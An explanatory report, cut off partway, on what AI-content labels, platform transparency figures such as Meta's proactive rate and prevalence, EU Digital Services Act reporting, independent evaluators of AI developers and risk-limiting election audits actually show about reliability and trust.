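Outsiders can measure coverage by posting AI-made files and counting the labels. In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* described a test using one video from OpenAI's Sora app. That month Indicator reported a test of 516 posts, and it followed up in March 2026 with *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the newest test on September 21, 2026, using 17 files from ten AI tools.

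| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms labeled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on each of 8 platforms | 1 of 8 (YouTube, in the video's description) |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | more than 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
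| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | 36 (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Coverage has probably improved, though the tests used different files and platforms. Instagram went from labeling 15 of 105 items in March to 14 of 17 in September, too large a change to be due to chance. It may have started reading C2PA data, since it labeled all the Google and OpenAI files in the later test. But YouTube, which labeled everything from OpenAI in March, missed the one OpenAI video in September. TikTok labeled neither of the two OpenAI files, although both carried C2PA data, which TikTok says it reads.

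These tests are close to a best case, because the testers uploaded files straight from the AI tool without trying to hide their origin. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files still carried detectable markers. Labels can cover much less of what people actually post. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted AI content automatically, and collected 43,798 AI-made posts over a month in 2025. TikTok's systems had labeled about 1% of them, creators had labeled about 30%, and another 12% mentioned AI in the caption.

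Rijsbosch and colleagues also looked for deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of things that exist or plausibly could. In August 2026 they found 400 posts with keywords such as "war", "flood" and "trump" and judged 43 to be deepfakes, of which only 14 had a label. For posts like these, the absence of a label therefore lowers the chance that a post is a deepfake from about 11% to about 8%. Even 8% may be too low, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fakery and probably missed the best fakes.

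Labels that people don't see are also of little use. Only 60% of the labels on Instagram posts in the wider sample were directly visible, and people had to open the description to find the others. Meta publishes counts of the labels its users see, but these counts can't show how many AI-made posts have no label.

### From the implied truth effect to implied authenticity

The idea that warnings might raise trust in items without them comes from research on fact-checking. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines. On a 100-point scale, a warning lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by about 3.2 points, while headlines without one seemed about 1.1 points more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings. The researchers called this increase the implied truth effect. It disappeared when they also labeled some headlines "verified", presumably because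 people could then tell that unmarked headlines were unchecked.

Explaining a labeling policy may not stop people from taking the absence of a warning as a sign of accuracy. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this implied truth effect persisted even after researchers explained the policy to participants. It also describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, some supposedly written by AI. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when people believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles.

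In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested whether AI labels have the same side effect. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with images generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three randomly chosen AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". For each post, participants rated whether the event in the picture had happened.

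Both labels lowered ratings of the labeled images by about 9 points out of 100 (0.27 standard deviations). Ratings of unlabeled images rose by about 1.9 points (0.057 standard deviations), a small increase that is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100 standard deviations). Among these, real photographs gained 2.4 points and AI images 1.1, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. The sample was young and skilled with the internet, so the results may not apply to older users.

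*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments in the United States, in which a total of 11,044 participants judged political news posts. Labeling only some of the AI images made the unlabeled ones seem more authentic, as in Germany. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share the labeled posts, even when the claims were true.

### Is the extra trust too much?

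In the German experiment, half the images were AI-made and half of those had labels. A participant who knew this but couldn't judge anything from the pictures should have raised her estimate of the chance that an unlabeled image was real from 50% to 67%. If she was already 90% sure from looking at the picture, she should have moved to about 95%. The actual rise was 1.9 points. The comparison is rough because participants didn't know these proportions and were rating whether an event had happened rather than whether the image was real, but on average they don't seem to have overreacted.

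The same is probably true of ordinary feeds. If 20% of items are AI-made and a platform labels only 12% of those, the chance that an unlabeled item is real rises by about 2 percentage points. Every platform in the September test labeled much more than 12%.

Partial labeling also seems to do more good than harm for AI images as a whole. In the German estimates, a label lowers belief in an AI image by 9.1 points and a missing label raises it by 1.9, so labeling lowers average belief in AI images if the platform labels more than about 17% of them. This assumes that the spillover (the extra trust in unlabeled items) stays the same at every level of coverage, which nobody has shown.

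The average is reassuring only about the size of the extra trust, which can be unwarranted for three other reasons.

Partial labeling may raise trust in unlabeled posts by the same amount regardless of what share of AI-made items a platform labels. Viewers should trust unlabeled posts more on a platform that labels 90% of AI-made items than on one that labels 10%. The German experiment can't show whether they do, because every participant who saw labels saw the same proportion. A future experiment could randomly assign people to feeds with 10%, 50% or 90% coverage and compare their trust in the unlabeled items. If trust rose equally in all three groups, viewers would not be adjusting it to how well the labels work.

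Viewers are also badly placed to notice when labeling gets worse. In a survey reported in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025), most participants thought that even occasional mistakes would make people lose trust in labels. But people can lose trust only over mistakes they discover. They will notice a missing label on an obviously artificial picture but probably not on a convincing one, which does more harm.

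Partial labeling makes people trust unlabeled content more, including deceptive fakes, which are the least likely to have a label. If none of these fakes are labeled, labels elsewhere in the feed can only make people believe them more. It is reasonable for a viewer to trust an unlabeled holiday photograph slightly more, but not an unlabeled video of a politician confessing to a crime a week before an election, since whoever faked such a video would have removed the markers that trigger a label.

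Third, people may infer from "this picture is real" that "this post is true". In the same survey, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged posts that paired a picture with a claim. Half the claims were false, both for human-made pictures and for AI images. One group saw no labels, while another saw a label on every AI image. For the second group, the absence of a label proved that a picture was human-made but gave no information about the claim. Yet people who saw labels found false claims more credible when they came with human-made pictures. That extra trust was unwarranted even though the labeling was perfect, because a real photograph can accompany a false claim, as when an old photograph of a flood is presented as yesterday's.

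People also made the opposite mistake, believing true claims less when the illustration had an AI label, as in the American experiments. Outside the experiment, a label may be evidence that a claim is false. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI images and had to rewrite false ones to make them true, but they were searching fact-checking sites, which mostly collect falsehoods.

### When people notice the label and are persuaded anyway

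Labels can also fail to have the effect regulators hope for. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages raised support for the policies by almost 10 points out of 100 on average, and the AI label made no detectable difference. Its effect compared with no label was 0.1 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so a large effect is very unlikely.

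Readers may have been right not to change their minds, because an argument is no weaker when a machine writes it. The researchers chose policies that few people had strong views on, and the messages used evidence and logic, so labels might matter more for emotional appeals or for claims that readers have to take on trust. Labels have sometimes made readers' judgments worse in such cases. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight short AI-written posts about food and health, half of them false. A red label warning of AI lowered the credibility of the correct posts and raised that of the false ones. Perhaps the label made people less sure of their own judgment, since most would have doubted the false posts without it.

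Labels that warn of harm may discourage sharing better than labels that describe how the content was made. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues in which both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. In the German experiment, "Misleading" and "AI-generated" lowered belief equally. A platform can apply an "AI-generated" label automatically, but somebody has to check a post's claim before the platform can call it misleading.

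## What transparency reports show and hide

Transparency reports are periodic publications in which an organization gives figures on its own enforcement. Most published enforcement figures leave out what the organization missed. For example, a count of the labels a platform applied omits the AI-made posts it failed to label. Facebook has published a report on enforcement of its content rules since 2018, and its parent company, Meta, now issues it twice a year for Facebook and Instagram. The report has more kinds of figures than most, and a leak in 2021 let outsiders compare some of them with employees' estimates.

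### The figures one by one

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* pairs each figure with a question. The table adds what each figure leaves out and includes the removal rate, which Meta does not publish.

| Figure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | How many items did the platform remove or otherwise act on? | Violations it missed |
| Proactive rate | What share of those items did it find before a user reported them? | Violations it missed |
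| Prevalence | What share of all views landed on violating content? | How many such views the platform prevented |
| Appealed and restored content | How many decisions did people contest, and how many items came back? | Mistakes that nobody contested or noticed |
| Precision | What share of removals was correct? | Violations it missed |
| Removal rate | What share of all violating items did it remove? | How many people saw them first |

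Suppose 1,000 posts on a platform break its hate speech rule in a month. The platform removes 50 of them, and its software found 48 of those before any user reported them. The proactive rate is 48/50, or 96%, and the removal rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. If the platform's posts get 10 million views that month and 5,000 of those are views of the hate speech, prevalence is 0.05%. A spokesperson could truthfully announce that software finds 96% of the hate speech the platform removes and that 99.95% of views are free of hate speech. The public could not tell from either figure that 950 of the 1,000 posts stayed up.

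The removal rate is harder to produce than the others because it requires an estimate of all the violating posts, including those nobody found. To make that estimate, a platform would have to label a random sample of everything people posted.

Removal counts are easy to publish but hard to interpret. Meta (2026) reported under the EU's code on disinformation that it acted on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same months, its estimate of fake accounts rose from 4% to 5% of daily users. Removals increased while the problem got worse, probably because more people were creating fake accounts.

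The proactive rate can improve when enforcement gets worse. Suppose the imaginary platform used to remove another 50 hate speech posts each month because users reported them. It removed 100 posts a month in total, of which software found 48, so the proactive rate was 48% and the removal rate was 10%. If the platform hides its reporting button and those 50 reports stop, the proactive rate doubles to 96% and the removal rate halves to 5%.

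A flood of spam has a similar effect. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives the example of spammers sharing 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If a platform normally acts on 1 million items and finds 60% of them first, finding all the spam first raises its rate to 96% for that period, even though its software hasn't changed. Counting rules also affect the rate. Meta used to count the comments under a user-reported post as reported too. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, it stopped doing so in late 2023, and the proactive rate rose for several kinds of violation.

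Prevalence is the best published figure because it includes what the platform missed. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that staff label a sample of views as violating or not. If prevalence is 0.05%, a random sample of 100,000 views will contain only about 50 violating ones, and the 95% confidence interval will run from about 0.036% to 0.064%. Meta therefore samples more heavily from the parts of its platforms where violations are more likely. For the rarest violations, it publishes only an upper limit on prevalence.

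Labeling errors can greatly distort such a small number. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless view in 1,000 as hate speech, they add 10 false cases to the 5 real ones in every 10,000 views, which triples the measured prevalence. Meta says it may have two people check a sample, with a third to settle disagreements. The prevalence figure also leaves out private messages.

An average doesn't show how violations are distributed among users. At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who views 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days. But if one user in a hundred gets half of all the exposure, that user sees about five such posts a day and the others see about one every 20 days. Critics cite total views instead. Fortune (2020) reported a calculation by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, that Facebook's users could be seeing hate speech up to 10 billion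 times a week. Facebook replied that its figure wasn't meant to describe the average user's experience.

Meta has changed which appeals it counts. From 2020 to early 2022, it left out people who told it they disagreed with a decision when it could not offer them a review. It now counts them if it does review the case. Its count of restored items also includes mistakes it found itself, so dividing restorations by appeals doesn't give the share of appeals that succeeded.

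### Facebook's hate speech figures and the leaked estimates

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a data scientist who had left Facebook, gave US regulators thousands of internal documents. Her lawyers argued that the company had misled investors about how much hate speech it removed. At the time, Facebook's published proactive rate for hate speech, the share of removed content it found before users reported it, was over 97%, up from 23.6% when it began reporting. It put prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, at 0.05%.

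Facebook's internal estimates instead measured how much rule-breaking content was removed. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reprints the opening of The Wall Street Journal's report on them. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for just 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% soon without a major change in strategy. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5%, and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes another document, which estimated that under 5% of all hate speech posted was deleted and called this "an optimistic estimate".

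Some of these estimates count views, others count posts, and some cover only automated removal, but all are low single-digit percentages. They are also consistent with the public figures, as the imaginary platform shows, so Facebook could publish accurate numbers and still lead readers to greatly overestimate its software.

Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice president for integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that removal is only one of the company's tools. When its software suspects hate speech but isn't confident enough to delete it, Facebook may show the post to fewer people or stop recommending the group it appeared in. A lower threshold for deletion would remove more posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and said the company had always called prevalence its most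 important measure.

Much of this is convincing. If the imaginary platform showed the 950 remaining posts to half as many people, prevalence would fall by nearly half and the removal rate would still be 5%. The leaked estimates even suggest that Facebook relied on something besides deletion. If deleting posts prevented only 5% of hate speech views, prevalence without any deletion would have been about 0.053% instead of 0.05%, so deletion could not have caused prevalence to fall by almost half in nine months.

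But prevalence would also fall if people posted less hate speech. Rosen attributed a significant portion of the drop to better AI, which outsiders could not check. Facebook also did not punish accounts whose posts it showed to fewer people. The documents suggest that the proactive rate was inflated much as in the example. About two years before the leak, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints.

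### Mistaken removals since January 2025

Later criticism of Meta focused on the opposite error, mistaken removals. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta ended fact-checking by outside organizations in the United States. It also decided to search proactively only for serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and to rely on user reports for the rest.

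Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) included precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision for the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

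About one removal in ten was thus still wrong in late 2025, at the better end of Kaplan's original range. A 75% drop in mistakes is consistent with this if Meta was removing much less. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly. If it cuts removals to 40 and gets 4 wrong, mistakes fall by 73%, but precision rises only from 85% to 90%. Meta did cut removals a great deal. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported a significant decrease in the number of Facebook posts removed as hateful.

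To its credit, Meta also reported that the same mistakes made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted, and put this figure next to the one-in-ten figure. Nightingale, writing for the conservative site The Post Millennial, reported the raw counts of more than 36.5 million items wrongly removed from Facebook and 16.2 million from Instagram in one quarter. As with SAVE, the one-in-ten figure is relevant to a user whose post has just been removed, while the 0.1% figure is relevant to a user who is about to post.

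All of these figures may leave out deleted accounts. Meta's *Precision* defines the measure by pieces of content, while the complaints Constantin reported in July 2026 were about deleted accounts. Errors also come in bursts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals in late 2025. In November 2026, some of Meta's own employees complained of wrongful deletions by its AI (Dobler, *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor*, 2026).

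Fewer mistaken removals are an improvement only if violations didn't increase by a similar amount. Meta says that prevalence has stayed about the same in most areas since the change. Violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to its detection technology. By mid-2026 it had risen to 0.20–0.21%, and Meta cited world events. Meta attributed several rises in prevalence in the third quarter of 2025 to better training for the people who label the samples. These explanations may be right, but Meta gives readers no evidence for them.

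Prevalence also depends on what the rules forbid. In January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to remove. Views of those posts no longer count as violating, so prevalence can hold steady or fall while users see more of what they would call hate speech. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, showing that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The group has an interest in finding a rise, but because it applies its own definition, its count and Meta's stable percentages could both be correct.

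Meta said in March 2026 that it would use AI to help estimate prevalence, starting with its next reports. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Each day it draws a random sample of views, weighted toward popular and risky posts, and a language model labels them. This allows much more frequent estimates than human labeling does. The designers test the model on examples with known answers. But the labeling model and the removal software may make the same mistakes. If neither recognizes a coded slur, posts that use it will stay up and also count as harmless.

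The prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026, and Meta credited language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If Meta introduced AI labeling in the same report, as planned, the new measurement method could account for some of the drop. Labeling the same sample with both methods would show how much.

### What European law requires

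The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) turns several of these voluntary disclosures into legal duties. Platforms must publish reports on their moderation that include indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and the number of decisions they reversed after complaints. They must also give users a reason for each restriction and send a copy, without personal data, to a public database.

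A user who disagrees can complain to the platform for free and then go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, though the body's decisions don't bind the platform. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit every year, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data and partly because its paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were genuine.

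The Act does not define accuracy, and overall accuracy is uninformative when violations are rare. A Commission template that took effect in July 2025 partly fixed this by requiring reports to also include precision and recall (also called sensitivity).

### What researchers found in the European data

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports under the new template, which cover the second half of 2025, with 630 million records that eight platforms had sent to the public database. The last two columns of the table count actions that the platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, so the two numbers in each row should match.

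| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Actions in its report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% | 20.9 million | none |
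| YouTube, without ads | 99% | 86% | 0.15% | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |

Facebook reported 100% accuracy for tools that missed almost half the violations. YouTube reported that its tools caught 3 of every 2,000 violations, yet it also reported 99.96% sensitivity for ads.

Differences this large may come more from the choice of denominator than from the software. On the imaginary platform, software found 48 posts, so its sensitivity is 4.8% if measured against all 1,000 violating posts and 96% if measured against the 50 that the platform removed. A reader who doesn't know which set a company used can't rank X above YouTube. For the same reason, the reader can't conclude that Facebook's sensitivity rose from under 5% in 2021 to 52% in 2025. The older estimates covered hate speech, and the newer figure covers all kinds of violation in the EU.

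Trujillo and colleagues found problems at all eight platforms. X sent almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the half-year was 31 days, though the law requires submission "without undue delay". Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database records as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already reported this contradiction in earlier data. The template asks for error figures in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24, and X covered seven. A speaker of Maltese or Estonian therefore can't learn from most platforms how accurate the software is in that language.

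Comparing a company's two counts can't show which is right when they conflict, and it can't detect actions the company left out of both. When the counts conflict, the platform may have misreported or read the same instructions differently. Matching counts show only that a company is consistent. Facebook's two counts agree fairly well, but the company reports that its software still misses nearly half the violations.

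Incomplete data also limit what people can learn from the database about a particular event. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.58 billion moderation actions from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections. Some platforms had described special measures for the elections, but their reported enforcement didn't change meaningfully. Either the measures made little difference to moderation, or the database was too coarse to register them, so voters could not use the records to find out whether the measures had worked.

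Outside dispute bodies provide a different kind of evidence because someone other than the platform reviews the post. Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body that began work in late 2024, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions. Like other reversal rates, this isn't an error rate, and it includes default decisions, made when the platform never supplied the content for review. The defaults show how often a right to outside review depends on the platform's cooperation.

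### Whether publishing figures changes trust

Accurate figures should sometimes lower trust. Someone who assumed that Facebook's removals were nearly always right should trust them less after learning that one in ten is wrong. The same figure might reasonably lead someone who had read only about wrongful bans to trust them more. An office that judges transparency by whether average trust rises will therefore be tempted to publish only figures that make it look good.

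Experiments on government transparency have found no reliable increase in trust. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) found that transparency had a small and sometimes negative effect on trust in the Netherlands and South Korea. The negative effect was much stronger in South Korea.

René Kizilcec (2016) studied students in an online course who were graded by other students, with the grades adjusted by an algorithm. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Also showing them the figures behind the grade removed the benefit of the explanation. The experiment measured how much students trusted the system, not whether it deserved their trust, so those who trusted it less after seeing more detail may have been right or wrong to do so.

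Evidence from medicine suggests that readers may struggle to tell a good figure from a flattering one. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. The doctors reasoned correctly in 10% of cases when the information came as percentages, and in 46% when it came as counts, such as 8 of every 1,000 people. Most platform users have less practice with such numbers than doctors. Even the December 2025 version of Meta's own page on precision gives an example in which precision is 98% to 99%, then mistakenly describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as "incorrectly identified".

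Press coverage often repeats the least informative number. *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (The New Indian Express, October 2026) reported that Meta had acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in six months and had found more than 97% of them proactively. Many readers will wrongly take this to mean that Meta catches 97% of all such material. Relative improvements are also easy to misread. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reported that new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Twice as much could mean 4% of it instead of 2%, or 80% instead of 40%.

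An experiment could test how the choice of figure affects readers' trust. Platform A is the imaginary one, with a proactive rate of 96% and a removal rate of 5%. Platform B removes 800 of 1,000 violating posts, but its proactive rate is only 50% because users reported half of those 800 first. Researchers could show some people the two proactive rates and others the number of posts each platform removed out of every 1,000 violating posts, which is 50 for A and 800 for B. If the first group trusted A more and the second trusted B more, whether their trust was warranted would depend on which figure they saw. I expect that result, but it needs testing with real reports.

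### Outside checks and the right to publish

Most people will never work through these figures, so their trust depends on whether somebody independent does. Facebook has invited such checks more than once. In 2019 a group of academics found that its main metrics were reasonable and that its method for checking reviewers' accuracy was well designed "if executed as described", according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). The academics had evaluated a description of the method, and they asked the company to be more open.

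In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm EY concluded that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects". According to the report, the firm assessed Meta's procedures for collecting, moving, adding up and reporting the data. This is good evidence that Meta counted correctly by its own definitions. But an accurately calculated proactive rate would pass such an assessment even if much hate speech stayed up.

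Who may publish the findings matters as much as who makes them. Suppose an assessor gives a favorable report to 90% of good systems and 30% of bad ones. A favorable report is useful evidence because it is three times as likely for a good system as for a bad one. If the company hires three such assessors, who judge independently, and releases only the best report, nearly every good system will have at least one favorable report, but so will about 66% of bad ones. The released report is then only 1.5 times as likely to be favorable for a good system as for a bad one. If the assessors can publish without the company's permission, the public also sees the unfavorable reports.

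AI developers made agreements of this kind in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would assess the company from inside. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

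METR has already used its freedom to publish, saying in November that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's own assessment of that speed-up, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers know that something is missing and have to rely on METR's account of what it showed. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform may cut confidential material from the audit report it publishes, but it must send regulators the complete version with its reasons for each cut, so a public authority can see whether it removed too much.

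## What election audits do for voter confidence

Readers of a transparency report can check a company's figures only through the company or an assessor it has let in. Paper ballots allow a stronger check, because officials can recheck a sample by hand in front of observers. A risk-limiting audit uses such a sample to limit the chance that a wrong election outcome goes uncorrected. The statistician Philip Stark introduced the method in 2007, and Colorado has used it routinely statewide since 2017. State election officials tend to assume that audits also make voters more confident, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

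### How a risk-limiting audit works

Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, describe the simplest kind, ballot polling, in which auditors look only at a random sample of the paper. Details vary, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Voters mark or check a paper ballot, and officials keep all the ballots secure.
2. Officials set a risk limit, say 5%. If the machines named the wrong winner, the chance that the audit fails to correct the result is at most 5%.
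3. Someone generates a random number, called the seed, often by rolling ten-sided dice in public. A program turns the seed into a list of ballots to pull, so nobody who tampered with the count could have known which ones the auditors would see.
4. Auditors find those ballots, read them by eye and apply a stopping rule. If the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, they stop.
5. If it isn't, they draw more ballots and test again. They continue until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand, in which case the hand count decides the election.

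The stopping rule uses a running score that starts at 1. If the machines reported 55% for the winner and 45% for the loser, each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.1 (55% divided by the 50% expected in a tie), and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. With a 5% risk limit, the audit stops when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

If the contest was really a tie, half of the ballots raise the score by a tenth and half lower it by a tenth, so on average the score doesn't change. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is lower still.

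If the machines were right, the score typically grows by about 0.5% per ballot, and it takes about 600 ballots to reach 20. Rivest (2015), in *DiffSum*, gives the general estimate for BRAVO, the standard version of this test:

expected ballots ≈ 2 × ln(1 / risk limit) / margin²

| Winner's margin | Ballots to sample at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |
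| 2 points | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |

The estimate is close to simulation results. For a 60–40 contest with a 10% risk limit, it gives 115 ballots, and *ClipAudit* (2017) reports a simulated average of 119.

The formula for an audit's sample size doesn't include the number of people who voted. A contest decided by 10 points needs about 600 ballots whether 50,000 or 5 million people took part. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a point, which would have required a sample of roughly a million ballots, so it made more sense to count every ballot.

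A second kind of audit needs fewer ballots. If officials have a record of how the system read each ballot, auditors can compare that record with the paper. Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, calculate that such an audit of Kenya's 2017 presidential election, with a 1% risk limit, would have needed 166 of 15.6 million ballots in the best case. By the formula above, ballot polling would have needed about 1,100.

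Ballot polling can also lead to a full hand count when the reported winner is correct. If the machines report 55–45 but the true result is 52–48, the winner's ballots won't come up often enough for the score to grow, and the audit will probably end in an expensive full count that confirms she won.

### What a finished audit proves, and what it can't catch

If the machine count gives the wrong winner, an audit with a 5% risk limit ends before a full hand count at most 5% of the time. If the count gives the right winner by about the reported margin, the audit will nearly always end early, provided the auditors are willing to draw enough ballots. An early finish is therefore about 20 times as likely when the outcome is right, which makes it much stronger evidence than an office's announcement that its equipment works. A voter who gave the reported result a 50% chance of being right should move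 to 95%, and one who gave it only 10% should move to 69%. The chance that the outcome is wrong therefore differs from the risk limit, because it also depends on how likely an error was in the first place.

The voter also has to believe that the auditors followed the procedure and that the paper ballots correctly record the votes. Dalela and colleagues stress that a risk-limiting audit requires a paper trail whose integrity officials have established. If someone removed, added or swapped ballots before the audit, the auditors would be checking the result against altered ballots. The ballots would also be wrong if a hacked ballot-marking device printed the wrong choice and the voter didn't notice.

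The audit also doesn't check who cast each ballot. A forged mail ballot that got past the signature check counts as valid, and so does a noncitizen's ballot. Genuine ballots that officials wrongly rejected are not among the ballots being audited, so no sample can include them. A successful audit is good evidence about the vote count, but it doesn't show whether signature software or SAVE worked.

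A risk-limiting audit checks only whether the right candidate won, not how often the machines made errors. It can therefore finish after 600 ballots even if the scanners misread thousands of others, as long as those errors didn't change the winner. Auditing one contest also gives no assurance about another on the same ballot unless the auditors test that contest too.

### Whether hearing about an audit raises confidence

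*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023), a working draft, reports a survey of 2,000 Americans. In one experiment, everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that audits had been done and had not changed the outcome. Two other groups read this too, and learned that one state's audit had found a difference in the total vote count, given as 0.02% to one group and 1% to the other.

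The table gives each group's confidence compared with the control group, converted into standard deviations. Asterisks mark the differences that were statistically significant.

| What people read | The candidate with the most votes won | The election was accurate and secure | Votes were counted as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits took place | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Audits found a 0.02% difference | 0.17* | 0.11 | 0.08 |
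| Audits found a 1% difference | 0.16* | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Merely mentioning audits had no effect on confidence. Giving a figure slightly raised confidence on one of the three measures, by about as much as staffing polling places with veterans did in Maricopa County. Even that result is shaky, because only two of the table's nine comparisons were significant, and the effect of the 1% figure stopped being significant when the researchers included people who had failed attention checks.

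An earlier experiment by Michael Traugott and Frederick Conrad (2012) found that telling voters about audits did raise trust. The results may differ because many people assume somebody already checks the count. The control group in the newer experiment was not told that there had been no audit, so participants who already assumed there was one learned nothing new from reading about it. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their design.

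The 0.02% and 1% figures had nearly the same effect, though the second is 50 times the first. A 1% difference is about four times Biden's margin in Georgia, so it ought to worry a reader more, even though the prompt included a statement that the outcome had not changed.

### Which features of an audit people respond to

In their second experiment, Jaffe and colleagues showed each participant three pairs of imaginary counties and asked which election result in each pair inspired more confidence. The counties varied at random in six ways: the share of votes audited, the size of the discrepancy, who ran the audit, whether the public could see the results, which party won, and whether the office was president or a school board seat.

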